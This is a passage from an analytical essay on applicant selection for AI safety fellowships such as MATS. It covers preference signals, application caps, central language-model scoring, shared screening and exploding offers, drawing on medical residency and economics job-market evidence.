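| Orthopaedic surgery | 30 | 26% | 0% |

When applicants have few signals, sending one helps, but programmes still interview many applicants who didn't signal them. When applicants have 25 or 30, an application without a signal is very unlikely to lead to an interview. An orthopaedics programme that receives no signal can infer that the applicant prefers at least 30 others, whereas a paediatrics programme can infer only that it is not among the applicant's top five.

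Part of the contrast must come from differences between the specialties. Surgical programmes have many more good applicants than they can interview, so they would be selective under any scheme, and the AAMC's figures aren't adjusted for applicants' qualifications. Changes within one specialty are more informative. When otolaryngology moved to 25 signals for the 2024 match, average applications per programme fell from 354 to 259, according to national figures cited in *Preference Signals and Interview Invitations*. *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties* reports that applications per applicant fell from 73 in 2022 to 49 in 2024. In orthopaedic surgery they fell from 80 to 47.

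The average otolaryngology applicant had 25 signals and sent 49 applications, but still wasted about half of those applications on programmes that were very unlikely to offer an interview.

Giving applicants a small number of signals seems to reduce application volume less than giving them a large number. Emergency medicine cut its allowance from seven signals to five for 2024–25, and interview rates hardly changed. The following season, its 4,093 applicants still sent about 52 applications each, according to the Council of Residency Directors in Emergency Medicine (CORD).

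Some specialties offer two grades of signal, gold for an applicant's favourites and silver for other serious choices. In 2025–26 the median anaesthesiology programme interviewed 67% of MD graduates who sent gold, 43% who sent silver and 1% who sent neither. In dermatology the figures were 61%, 14% and 0%. Gold signals remain informative because each applicant has few of them, and the silver allowance in effect limits how many applications are worth sending. Two grades are harder to explain than one, and applicants who misunderstand them may waste their gold signals.

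Popular programmes can still receive too many signals for these to be much help. According to *2026-27 Tiered Program Signals for IM Residency Programs*, from the AAIM, an alliance of academic internal medicine departments, the average university programme receives 218 gold signals and 726 silver ones, compared with 67 and 288 for independent community programmes. A programme with over 900 signals has to choose among them much as it would have chosen among applications. *Program Signaling and Geographic Preferences in the United States Residency Match* (Ozair, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) cites data from 2022 in which a quarter of the programmes in each specialty received nearly half the signals. Little-known programmes receive fewer signals, and each one is probably more informative.

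A signal does not outweigh everything else about an applicant. The median family medicine programme interviewed 12% of international graduates who signalled and 4% of those who didn't, but 49% of MD graduates who sent no signal. Programmes also look at whether the rest of the application agrees with the signal. In anaesthesiology, the AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Signaling, Geographic Preferences, & Interview Invitations* (2026) reports an interview rate of 59% for applicants who sent a gold signal and preferred the programme's region, and 26% for those who sent one but preferred another region.

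Recent falls in applications may overstate the effect of signals, because the number of applicants has also fallen. In diagnostic radiology, applications per programme fell by 33% between 2023 and 2026, from 947 to 639. The Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) attributes the 20% fall in applications per applicant directly to signalling, but the number of applicants also fell by 15.5%, which accounts for over two-fifths of the total drop. Nationally, Fritz reported in *Update from Leadership*, an AAMC newsletter, that total residency applications were nearly 7% lower at the start of the 2026 season, and suggested that signals and better information had helped. On the APDR's count, there were also about 6% fewer applicants. The two counts were probably made at different times, but most of the national drop may reflect fewer people applying.

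A fellowship would probably do best to give each applicant a small number of signals. If each applicant at MATS's stream stage in summer 2026 had two, the average stream would get about 46 signalled applications. A mentor could read those in under eight hours, instead of 33 for all the applications, and then skim the rest. If a quarter of the streams drew half the signals, those streams would get about 92 signalled applications each, which would take 15 hours to read.

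Mentors would learn more from signals that covered several programmes. Most people accept MATS's offers, so a MATS stream faces little risk of rejection. People who decline probably often do so for another programme, and a signal that only ranks streams within MATS would not reveal that risk.

### Limits on applications and interviews

Orthopaedics gives each applicant 30 signals, which works almost like a limit of 30 applications, except that applicants can still pay to send extra, hopeless ones. A programme could instead refuse to accept more than a set number of applications from each person. In the model of Arnosti and colleagues, this remedy helps applicants most.

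Advice alone is unlikely to persuade applicants to apply to fewer programmes. *More Is More*, a study of emergency medicine applicants, found that over a third of those who were "competitive" or "very competitive" applied to more programmes after talking to faculty advisers. An adviser who wants the best for one student has no reason to recommend fewer applications for the benefit of other applicants.

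MATS's figures give some idea of how much reading time an application limit would save. In summer 2026, about 307 people applied to more than ten streams, averaging about 18 applications each. If MATS had limited everyone to ten applications, and nobody had otherwise changed their behaviour, streams would have received about 2,400 fewer applications, or a quarter of the total. The average stream's reading time would have fallen from 33 hours to about 24.

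But a limit of ten applications would constrain some of the strongest applicants, who tend to apply widely. They would presumably drop the streams they liked least, and some mentors would lose their best candidate without knowing it. This would probably mostly affect newer mentors and unusual projects, which applicants add to their lists after the famous names.

A limit would also hurt the applicants who know least about their chances. Someone with friends in the field can find out which mentors want which skills and use ten applications well, while an outsider has to guess and has fewer other applications to make up for a bad guess. A limit at one programme may also just move applications to others. Applicants who can send only ten to MATS may use the time they save to apply to Astra and Pivotal.

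Trials of a strict limit on applications are hard to find, and most of the evidence concerns interviews in medicine. According to *Application Fever*, a review of residency applications, the median number of interviews completed by successful applicants rose from 10 to 13 over a decade, and one programme put the cost in lost clinical work at $3,736 per interviewee. *Over-Application and Interviewing in the 2021 United States Primary Care Virtual Recruitment Season* used a statistical model to estimate that primary care programmes could drop 31.5% of their interviews, about 38,000 a year, with minimal changes to who matched where.

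That estimate removes interviews that were unlikely to matter according to the model, and assumes that applicants and programmes would otherwise behave the same way. A real limit would make each remaining interview more valuable and change how people used it. It also matters which interviews are removed. *Reducing Over-Interviewing in the Anesthesiology Residency Match* (Love, Dexter and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,300 applicants to 32 programmes to examine the effect of not interviewing people who were very unlikely to match. Its model's inputs included exam scores, home address and the rank of the applicant's medical school. If programmes used such predictions, people from distant places and lower-ranked schools could lose their chance to prove the predictions wrong.

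Limits can also target the wrong problem. After emergency medicine programmes failed to fill many places, some doctors blamed a few applicants for hoarding interviews and called for caps. *Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match* found little sign of hoarding. In 2023, pairs of programmes shared on average only 12% of their interviewees, and applicants' ranked lists had lengthened by about one programme since 2020. There had been too few applicants, and capping interviews would not have increased their number.

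A gentler design limits applications only in an early round. American universities with single-choice early admission let school pupils apply early to only one of them, which also makes the application a strong signal. *Perspectives of Stakeholders About an Early Result Acceptance Program* reports a survey on support for a similar round in obstetrics and gynaecology, in which each applicant could send three applications and between a quarter and half of the positions would be available. In the ordinary season, 76% of the applicants surveyed had received an interview at one of their top three choices, but it isn't known how many would have got a place. Most respondents liked the idea, but support for a proposal is weak evidence about how it would work.

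### Central scoring at MATS

Even with signals and application limits, each mentor judges applicants separately, so 20 mentors may all be judging the same person. With shared screening, some of that work is done only once. MATS let each stream review its own applicants until its winter 2026 cohort, when it added some central review. It moved to fully central scoring in summer 2026.

Under the new system, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics. For empirical research, the track that most applicants chose, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for the overall score:

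score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

The technical skills score is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS then multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant with 3 out of 4 for research, 2.8 for technical skills and 2 for soft skills scores 2.78 overall if their experience is directly relevant. A physicist with the same three scores but distant experience gets 2.18 overall, and may never reach a mentor.

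The analysis uses a statistic called the AUC to measure how well the score predicted mentors' choices. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The score's AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but this overstates how well it predicted mentors' choices, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the streams, and streams could rank only those applicants. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68.

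The score gave some information about what mentors wanted, but mentors still had much to decide. Streams ranked 29% of the people in the top fifth of scores, 8% of those in the next fifth, and 3% or fewer of those in the bottom three-fifths, though most people in the bottom three-fifths had no chance to be ranked.

MATS advanced some applicants whose scores were too low for the normal route, and their results hint at how many good applicants the cut-off excluded. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams ranked 11% of one group of 118 such applicants, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the streams. In another group, which MATS advanced because of high coding-test scores, streams ranked 5 of 14. These figures show that mentors wanted some people whom the score alone would have rejected, but they can't give an error rate because the two groups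 were not a random sample of those below the cut-off.

One formula also has to serve mentors with different needs. In the same analysis, interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. An excellent applicant for one group can look mediocre when the scores for both are averaged. Separate scores for each type of stream would help, although each would be based on fewer past decisions.

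### Does screening predict good work?

Predicting which applicants mentors will choose helps save mentors' time, but it is less useful if mentors choose badly. MATS can partly check whether they choose well, because mentors rate their fellows during the programme.

The coding test that MATS used for several years did poorly on this check. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 in the three cohorts before summer 2026. Its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, each based on 57 to 71 fellows. Their average is about −0.09, and a strong positive relationship among fellows would be very unlikely to produce such results.

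The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, but the data can't show whether it is, because mentors rated only people MATS had admitted. Fellows with low coding scores presumably got in because they were impressive in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding ability. The test could be good at ruling out people who can't program even if it doesn't predict who will do best among those who can.

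Other information did somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the test with education, background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publications and independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. (The analysis summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.) These percentages probably overstate how well the same information would predict ratings in future cohorts, because with about 60 fellows and seven predictors, random numbers would be expected to explain about 12%.

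Two things, however, make the predictions look less accurate than they are. First, the fellows had already passed a selection that removed the weakest applicants, and predictions look worse in such a group. Second, the ratings are imprecise. Mentors tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything at once, so their four ratings mostly measured one general impression. If mentors' impressions were a poor guide to fellows' work, even a perfect prediction of the work would correlate poorly with the ratings.

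There is little evidence yet on whether central review selects better fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds no clear jump in selection quality when MATS introduced partial central review, although the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose to 40%, from 25% in the previous cohort. However, the mentors had also changed, and MATS had calculated the earlier cohorts' overall ratings differently. The analysis has no ratings for summer 2026, the first cohort selected under the full system.

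### What noisy judgements mean for matching

Suppose application data explain a quarter of the variation in how well fellows do, and that application scores and fellows' performance both follow a bell curve. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the better application will be the better fellow about two times in three. If application data explained 8% of the variation, the chance would be 59%, and if they explained 34%, it would be 70%. For two applicants next to each other on a ranked list, the chance is barely above 50%.

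Any matching procedure is subject to this uncertainty because it relies on mentors' rankings. Redesigning the procedure so that a mentor gets their third choice instead of their fourth may not improve research. Placing a mathematician with the theory group instead of the biosecurity group can still matter a great deal, because the difference in fit is large and visible in advance.

Noise also weakens the case for spending many hours ordering the top of a list. Screening seems to work best for identifying people to reject. Streams almost never ranked people marked for rejection by the language model, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. If mentors saw these recommendations, they may have been following them, which would make the low ranking rate among rejected people weaker evidence that the screening works. Still, a programme could reasonably use a central score to remove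 clear mismatches, treat the people near the top as roughly equal, and let mentors choose among them based on interests, trial work and whether they get on.

### Sharing tests, references and near misses

Programmes could also share screening. MATS and Astra already reuse each other's test scores and references, so applicants do not have to take similar tests twice and referees do not have to rewrite the same letter. For someone applying to seven programmes, a common coding test and one set of references could save many hours without requiring any programme to change whom it admits.

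The value of shared screening depends on which information is shared. If a coding score predicts admission but has no proven link to later work, sharing it could spread the same mistake to every programme that uses it. In MATS's data, references from AI safety organisations were the type of reference most strongly linked to being ranked by a stream, but they added little to predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was included. Sharing these references would help people who are already known in the field, at the expense of newcomers.

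A more ambitious proposal is for programmes to share the names of applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as those on MATS's waiting list, if the applicants agree. A smaller programme that received these names could skip much of its own search, and the applicants would get another chance without spending another 20 hours on forms.

Trust is one obstacle to referrals, because the receiving programme must believe that the referred applicants are good, and the sender has some reason to keep its best reserves for itself. MATS also needs its waiting list until its places are full, and by then other programmes may have finished choosing. Some applicants will worry that a referral shows that MATS turned them down.

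Shared screening also raises privacy concerns. An applicant may be happy for Astra to see a test score but not a mentor's remarks after a bad interview. Referees may have written frankly because they expected only one reader. Applicants could tick a box to allow their own materials to be shared, but they can't give permission on behalf of a referee.

A shared database of every applicant's scores would save the most work, but its mistakes would also do the most damage, because able applicants would have fewer independent chances of being accepted. Suppose three programmes each mistakenly reject 40% of the people who would do well. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only about 6% of those people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they rely on one shared score, all three reject the same 40%. The true difference would be smaller, because real programmes look at the same CVs and already make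 some of the same mistakes.

Shared screening could also preserve old mistakes. Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get past the early stages. Some of this is probably persistence and some is real improvement. If every programme could see a low score from last year, it would count against these returning applicants.

These objections are much weaker when programmes share only positive assessments. If a programme is told only that MATS's mentors wanted someone, it can look more closely at that person. Other applicants' chances fall slightly if places go to the people referred, but a single bad score can't shut them out everywhere.

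## Offers with short deadlines

The psychologists' rules let applicants hold an offer until four in the afternoon, but programmes still looked for applicants who would accept at once. Without such a rule, a programme can make an exploding offer, which expires after a short time. The alternative is an open offer, which the applicant may hold until a late deadline shared by all programmes.

### The applicant's choice

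Suppose Sam offers Lena a place that is worth 60 to her. With probability p, Ruth will later offer her one worth 100. If Lena ends up with neither, she will stay in her present job, which is worth 20.

If Sam's offer explodes, Lena must choose between a certain 60 and a gamble that is worth, on average,

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p.

The gamble is better only when p is more than one half. If Sam's offer stays open, she can wait for Ruth and still fall back on Sam, so waiting is worth

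100p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 40p.

This is more than 60 whenever Ruth might make an offer at all.

| Chance of the better offer | Accept Sam now | Refuse Sam and wait | Hold Sam's open offer | Cost to Lena of the short deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 36 | 68 | 8 |
| 40% | 60 | 52 | 76 | 16 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 70% | 60 | 76 | 88 | 12 |
| 90% | 60 | 92 | 96 | 4 |

The deadline does little harm to people who are nearly sure what will happen next. It does the most harm in the middle of the table, where Lena's decision is also hardest. She may also misjudge p, since few applicants know their chances to within five percentage points. Suppose she is waiting to hear from four programmes, each worth 100 to her. If each has an independent 15% chance of accepting her, she has a 48% chance of at least one offer and should take Sam's place. If each chance is 20%, she has a 59% chance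 of at least one offer and should refuse it.

Lena's decision also depends on her fallback. If her present job were worth 50, she should refuse Sam whenever p exceeded 20%. If she had no job and valued her fallback at zero, she should refuse only if p exceeded 60%. Short deadlines therefore put the most pressure to accept on people with poor fallbacks.

This assumes that Lena cares only about averages, but most people also dislike risk. If her satisfaction rose with the square root of these values, she would refuse Sam only if p were above 59%, even with the original fallback of 20.

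Bauer, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Exploding Offers, Risk Aversion and Welfare*, showed that such caution can be enough to make exploding offers the norm. In their model, an ordinary employer with one vacancy approaches candidates in turn, and any of them may later hear from a better employer. If the candidates are sufficiently risk-averse, the employer does best to make offers that expire as soon as the rules permit, even if no rival is hurrying. Most candidates are too cautious to refuse such an offer, and a longer deadline would give better offers more time to arrive.

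In the model, a rule that sets a minimum response time can hurt the candidate an employer likes most. An employer that must wait a week for each answer may skip a favourite who will probably refuse, because it could lose its other candidates in the meantime. If the favourite then gets no better offer, they end up with nothing. A complete ban on exploding offers avoids this. Bauer and colleagues proved that such a ban is best for candidates as a group, provided that the candidates the employer prefers are, on average, at least as keen on the job as the others. Short deadlines do have one benefit for candidates in the model. The job is more likely to go to someone who really wants it, because those who accept under pressure tend to be the ones who value it most.

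### Why a programme sets a short deadline

For Sam, a short deadline can secure a candidate who might otherwise go elsewhere. Suppose Lena, his first choice, is worth 10 to him and Omar, his second, is worth 8. If p is 40%, Lena will accept an exploding offer, and Sam gets 10. With an open offer, he would lose her to Ruth 40% of the time. Even if Omar were certain to wait, Sam would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2.

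If p is 70%, Lena will refuse the exploding offer, but Sam can then immediately turn to Omar and get 8. With an open offer, Sam would get Lena 30% of the time, but if she declined, Omar might no longer be available. The open offer would be better only if Omar were at least 89% likely to still be available at that point. If Omar were worth only 5 to Sam, a 57% chance would be enough. A short deadline therefore appeals most to a mentor who has several good applicants and worries about losing them all, and least to one who needs a particular person.

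In *Acceptance Deadlines and Job Offer Design*, Li and Zhao (2024) analysed a fuller version of this problem, in which the employer doesn't know how good the preferred candidate's alternatives are. A longer deadline makes the employer more likely to hire candidates with promising alternatives and less likely to hire the rest. They also found that an employer gains by letting candidates ask for more time. If the second choice is no longer available by the deadline, the employer has nothing to gain from withdrawing the offer. A fellowship could allow such requests without consulting any other programme.

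Too short a deadline can also drive an applicant away. *Ultimatum Deadlines* (Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2009) presents a model in which each applicant has a shortest deadline they will tolerate. According to Li and Zhao's account of this work, an employer that is less certain of the applicant's limit should allow more time.

Long deadlines can even help a programme keep people. Lena will accept a rival place worth 50 if she has only her fallback of 20, but she will turn it down if she is holding Sam's offer of 60. Zorc and Tsetlin (2016), in *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives*, call this effect acceptance deterrence. The employer may do better with a long deadline when the effect is strong and with an exploding offer when it is weak.

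Darden's *The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers*, a business school's summary of this research, gives two rules of thumb. Deterrence is strong when a candidate's chances of getting other offers change during the season, as in hiring from business schools, where different industries recruit at different times. It is weak when the employer would hear about a rival offer and could respond to it, as often happens in small academic markets. AI safety fellowships seem to have both features, since programmes decide at different times of year but the field is small enough for them to hear about each other's offers.

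Theory alone doesn't settle which deadline a programme should choose. INSEAD Knowledge's *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline* describes a model in which fully rational employers would, with one exception, make offers that expire immediately. Lippman and Mamer's *Exploding Offers* models one buyer competing for an asset, and the best choice there depends so much on the details that "almost anything can occur".

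### Whether applicants hold it against the employer

These models leave out what happens after an offer is accepted. The mentor has to work with the fellow for months, and a fellow who felt pressured into accepting may be a less willing colleague. Neil Bearden, Ilia Tsetlin and Nelson Lau, of the business school INSEAD, tested this with a game, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *When Deadlines Don't Work*.

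In one study, 102 MBA students played either employers or candidates. If a candidate accepted an employer's offer, both got €80. Candidates who turned down an exploding offer had a 50% chance of a better one worth €200 and otherwise got nothing. Candidates with an extended offer could find out whether they would get the better one before deciding. Candidates who accepted the employer's offer then had to either add €40 to the employer's payoff or subtract €40 from it, without affecting their own.

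In the first study, students who had accepted exploding offers punished the employer 55% of the time, compared with 10% for those who had accepted extended offers. In a second study with a broader group of participants, the rates were 39% and 6%. At the students' rates, an accepted exploding offer was worth about €76 to the employer and an accepted extended offer about €112. Exploding offers did not win more candidates either, since only 32% of the students accepted them. Employers still made them 39% of the time in the first study and 55% in the second. People who would have accepted an exploding offer themselves were more likely to make one.

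The acceptance rate was low because refusing was worth €100 on average, so a candidate who wanted the most money and didn't mind risk should have refused. More candidates might have accepted if the better offer had been less likely. Punishing also cost candidates nothing in the game, whereas a fellow who works badly out of resentment harms their own research and references. The experiment gives good evidence that people dislike exploding offers, but it probably overstates how much a mentor would suffer for making one.

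### A laboratory market with three sets of rules

A single employer may gain from a short deadline while the market as a whole gets worse. An earlier version of *Market Culture* compared a dozen real markets and found that hiring happened far in advance where employers could make exploding offers and workers could not go back on an acceptance. But this field evidence is hard to interpret because the markets differed in many other ways, so Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, built small markets in a laboratory and changed only the rules about offers.

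Each market had five firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six applicants, who would turn out to have qualities from 1 to 6. A firm could hire one applicant, and each then earned the product of their qualities. The best firm and the best applicant would earn 30 points each if matched. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

The market lasted nine periods. In periods one, four and seven, every applicant received a random score from 1 to 10, and the ranking of applicants by total score determined their final quality. Firms saw everybody's scores, while applicants saw only their own. A firm that hired in period one had therefore seen only one of the three scores it would have seen by waiting until period seven. In each period, a firm could make one offer if it had not yet hired anyone and had no offer outstanding.

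Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules:

- Firms could choose between exploding offers, which lapsed at the end of the period, and open offers, which applicants could hold until period nine. Acceptances were binding.
- Firms could make only open offers, and acceptances were binding.
- Firms could make either kind of offer, but an applicant could renege on an acceptance at a cost of one point. This was always less than the gain from moving to a better firm.

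They ran seven sessions under the first set of rules and six under each of the others, with students at Harvard Business School. Each session had 20 markets in a row, and participants earned ten cents a point. Hiring dates were similar under all three sets of rules in the first five markets, then diverged. The results below are for the last five markets, when participants had experience.

| | Exploding offers, binding acceptances | Open offers only | Reneging allowed |
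|---|---|---|---|
| Markets where the first lasting acceptance came after one score | 71% | 0% | 30% |
| After two scores | 29% | 23% | 10% |
| After all three scores | 0% | 77% | 60% |
| Offers made before period seven, per session | about 44 | about 12 | about 12 |
| Share of the best possible total payoff | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Blocking pairs per market | 3 | about 1 | about 1 |

When firms could make binding exploding offers, they nearly always did. Hiring moved earlier and also spread out over time. In 32 of the 35 markets, at least five periods passed between the first acceptance and the last, so few participants were available at any one time. Hiring was less spread out under the other rules, even though most firms still made exploding offers when applicants could renege.

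The efficiency figures look close together because even a random assignment would have produced 75% of the best possible total. On a scale where random assignment is 0% and the best possible total is 100%, the three results are about 72%, 84% and 92%. The blocking-pair count includes only pairs in which at least one side already had a match. Both measures leave out one reneging session, in which one applicant never accepted any offer. Including it makes the efficiency gap between exploding offers and reneging less certain (p = 0.07), but the gap in blocking pairs remains clear.

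Exploding offers helped some participants and hurt others. The second-weakest firm earned 45% more than it did with open offers only, while the strongest firm earned 16% less. Among applicants, the two best lost 10% or 11%, and the one ranked fourth gained 49%. Less prestigious programmes may therefore have good reason to oppose a ban on exploding offers, which let them recruit people they would otherwise lose.

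The experiment had little congestion, because firms had three periods to make offers after each new score. Niederle and Roth acknowledge that short deadlines can help in a congested market by letting an employer make more offers before time runs out. A fellowship with five weeks to fill a place could make 17 offers in succession instead of five by cutting the time to reply from a week to two days. Short deadlines may do more good than harm if the place would otherwise stay empty.

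Reneging is also harder in real life than in the experiment. American graduate schools permit it before 15 April, and gastroenterologists adopted a similar rule when they set up a new match. But Niederle and Roth doubted that young orthopaedic surgeons could safely go back on promises to senior ones, whom they would keep meeting in a small specialty. A new AI safety researcher who depends on a mentor's reference is in much the same position.

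### How a few early acceptances move everyone

The early hiring in the experiment could have been avoided. Niederle and Roth proved in their *Addendum to Market Culture* (2008) that under all three sets of rules there is an equilibrium in which firms make no offers until all three scores are known, because nobody gains by moving early if everyone else waits. But with exploding offers and binding acceptances, a few nervous applicants are enough to break this equilibrium.

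If everybody waits, the firm of quality 2 will hire the applicant of quality 3. But in period one it sees an applicant with an excellent first score, whose final quality will probably be higher than 3. Making that applicant an exploding offer is worthwhile if there is a fair chance they will accept. The firm has no reason to try if everyone would refuse, but a single applicant who is unwilling to turn down a guaranteed job is enough to make early offers worthwhile.

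That acceptance also hurts the best firm, which can no longer hire this applicant. If it expects to lose more of the best applicants this way, it should start making early offers too, even though it will sometimes choose badly. As the better firms fill their places, waiting gets riskier for the applicants who remain. In the earlier example, Lena would refuse Sam's offer if her chance of an offer from Ruth were 60%. If Ruth might already have hired someone else, that chance could fall to 40%, and Lena should then accept Sam's offer, even though she is no more nervous than before.

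When offers stay open, a firm has no reason to make them early. An applicant can hold an early offer while waiting for something better, so the firm keeps only the people whom no better firm wants. A firm that makes an open offer in period one gives up the chance to learn more and gains nothing. Letting applicants renege on an early acceptance has the same effect, because accepting no longer takes them off the market.

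Applicants in the experiment mostly behaved this way. When firms could make only open offers, applicants committed early to a firm while a better one was still available about twice per session, out of some 70 opportunities. When they could renege, they did so about five times out of 45. The occasional early commitment did little damage, because firms could not count on the next applicant doing the same.

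This process may be weaker at most fellowships because they have so many applicants. Using a two-period model, Pan (2018) found in *Exploding offers and unraveling in two-sided matching markets* that exploding offers make early hiring more likely, but that markets with more workers than jobs tend to be less vulnerable to it. A programme with a long waiting list is hurt less by losing one person. But several programmes may still compete for the same few outstanding applicants, and the process could begin with those applicants.

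### The case of junior economists

Niederle and Roth themselves pointed to an exception to the pattern. Many economics departments gave new PhDs short deadlines, yet for years the market had largely opened at the profession's winter meetings. The meetings probably kept offers from moving earlier, because departments interviewed candidates there in January and an offer in November would have meant hiring someone they had barely met. A short deadline did less harm when most employers made offers at about the same time.

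Interviews moved online during the Covid pandemic, and this protection weakened. In January 2022, *The economics of exploding job market offers* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, passed on reports from Twitter that departments were interviewing early and making offers with short deadlines. A year later, Roth's *Advice on dealing with exploding offers in the Economics job market* (2023) described a student who had two offers with one-week deadlines but had visits to other departments arranged through February. Roth wrote that such offers were "still not the norm" in economics and that asking for more time had a good chance of success. He suggested that some departments might merely have copied the deadline from a template, and that others might fear losing their remaining candidates but might agree to an extension if they could cut it short later.

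The AEA responded in *AEA Guidance on the 2023-24 Economics Job Market Cycle* (Rousseau, 2023) by asking employers to keep offers open until at least 31 January and to give candidates at least two weeks to decide. Employers under heavy pressure could give one week, preferably with advance warning. The AFA, the equivalent body in finance, also recommended two weeks for the 2024–25 season, with 10 February as the earliest deadline. In marketing, the AMA's *Best Practices for the Fall North American Rookie Job Market* gives the same two-week minimum. These recommendations show that the associations were worried, but not how many employers made exploding offers or followed the guidance.

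Marginal Revolution doubted there was much to worry about. It argued that when top candidates decide quickly, jobs open up for people further down the list, and departments stop wasting time on candidates they can't get. The blog also argued that an earlier season may do little harm if employers learn hardly anything about candidates between November and January, and that people who take a worse job to avoid risk get the security they wanted.

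The point about the queue is sound, and it applies to fellowships with waiting lists. The point about information is only partly right for them. A mentor may learn little about an applicant by waiting from September to November, but the applicant may learn which other mentors want them, and an exploding offer forces them to decide before they find out. Much of a fellowship's benefit depends on fit, so losing this information hurts mentors as well as applicants.

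### Offer rules at mentorship programmes

Several fellowships make offers before they have seen every application. ERA, which runs an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, England, set a deadline of 13 September 2026 for its winter programme but said it would review applications as they arrived and make offers as soon as it found suitable people. On an early page, SPAR told applicants to be ready to interview for projects, or accept them, at short notice. Anthropic set a single closing date of 12 January 2026 for its cohorts starting in May and July.

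A programme with rolling review need not make exploding offers, since it could accept someone in August and let them decide in November. ERA's announcement gives no deadline for replying to an offer, and SPAR's "short notice" could mean a day or a fortnight. Evidence like this is not enough to show how often fellowships make exploding offers.

Whether a deadline is too short depends on when other programmes make their offers, not just on the number of days. An applicant who has two weeks to answer an offer in late September must decide without knowing whether the programme they prefer will accept them, if that programme announces its decisions in November. Two weeks would be ample if both programmes made their offers on the same day. A fellowship can therefore make exploding offers unintentionally by deciding before the others.

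Rolling offers can turn into exploding ones, as they did in admissions to Israeli gap-year programmes. According to *Matching for the Israeli "Mechinot" Gap-Year Programs* (2019), candidates used to visit the programmes over several months, while each programme built its group one person at a time. Before choosing the next member, a programme needed to know which accepted candidates were coming, so it often gave them only days to reply. An attractive candidate might get such an offer from the first programme they visited, before seeing any others. Candidates asked for extensions, both sides timed their moves strategically, and some people changed their minds after accepting. Others had to turn down a programme they preferred because they had already committed to another. A fellowship that wants a balanced cohort and admits people as they apply has the same reason to set short deadlines.

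A ten-week summer research fellowship at Stanford avoids this pressure while still making rolling offers. According to Stanford's *Fellowship Timeline*, most applicants for summer 2027 will hear by 8 March, and everyone selected has until 22 March to commit. Someone who gets an offer on 1 February has seven weeks to decide, and someone who gets one on 8 March has two. Some people will hold places they eventually decline, but the fellowship starts on 21 June, which leaves 13 weeks after the deadline to fill them.

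## Why hiring dates drift earlier

Exploding offers make unraveling, the drift of offers to earlier dates, more likely. Economists disagree about what sets it off.

### Four stages

Roth and Xing (1994), in *Jumping the Gun*, traced the timing of hiring in several dozen markets, most of them for newly qualified professionals. They described a typical history in four stages: early offers spread, an organisation tries to impose common dates, a central body takes over the matching, and recruiting then starts before the central match. Some markets skip a stage or return to the first.

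Hiring by American law firms illustrates the first stage. In the 1950s and 1960s, law students mostly found jobs around the time they graduated. In the early 1970s, firms began to hire many second-year students as "summer associates". Large firms began filling most of their permanent jobs from this group, so they competed for summer associates instead of graduates. By the late 1970s they were making summer offers to first-year students, and by the mid-1980s to some people who had not yet started law school. In 1988 the National Association for Law Placement told firms to keep every offer open for at least two weeks. Some firms complied but offered a signing bonus only to students who accepted much sooner.

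The clinical psychologists reached the second stage with their telephone day. They introduced common dates for the 1973 season and kept them for 25 years, but repeatedly had to change the rules. They cut the time offers had to stay open from five days to three in 1976, and to one in 1978. Surveys still found that 10% to 25% of applicants had received an offer before the permitted day. Large Japanese companies had less success with common dates for recruiting graduates. In a 1984 survey by their employers' federation, 88% of companies wanted to keep the agreement, but the same percentage admitted to breaking it.

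Dental surgery moved to the third stage after common dates failed there too. In a 1984 survey, just over 70% of residency directors said that an applicant had accepted a firm offer from them and later withdrawn. Only three directors admitted making offers before 3 November, but 39 residents reported receiving an offer that early. The specialty soon commissioned a central match, which by 1992–93 also covered other dental residencies and offered 1,204 positions.

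Toronto's law firms reached the fourth stage. Canadian law graduates must spend a year "articling" at a firm before they can join the bar, and in 1986 Toronto adopted a central match for these places. Larger firms then began hiring second-year students for the summer, and most of those students returned to the same firm to article. The match still helped these firms. Before it existed, one of them usually made twice as many offers as it had places and risked too many people accepting.

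Roth and Xing chose markets that had experienced timing problems, so their survey shows how unraveling develops but not how common it is. They also found fields in which hiring had moved later. In chemistry, for example, about two new PhDs took a postdoctoral post in 1970 for each one who went straight into an ordinary academic job. By 1990, the ratio was about nine to one. A university with plenty of candidates can wait to see how they perform elsewhere before hiring.

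### Unstable outcomes

One reason to hire early is to avoid a bad match later. Suppose Ruth, Sam and a little-known mentor called Tess have one place each. To any applicant, a place is worth 10 with Ruth, 9 with Sam and 1 with Tess. Three people apply. By the end of the season everyone will know who is best, second and third, and these applicants will be worth 4, 2 and 1 to any mentor. Early in the season, Lena is only the favourite. She has a two-thirds chance of finishing first and a one-sixth chance each of finishing second or third. (The numbers come from an example in Roth and Xing.)

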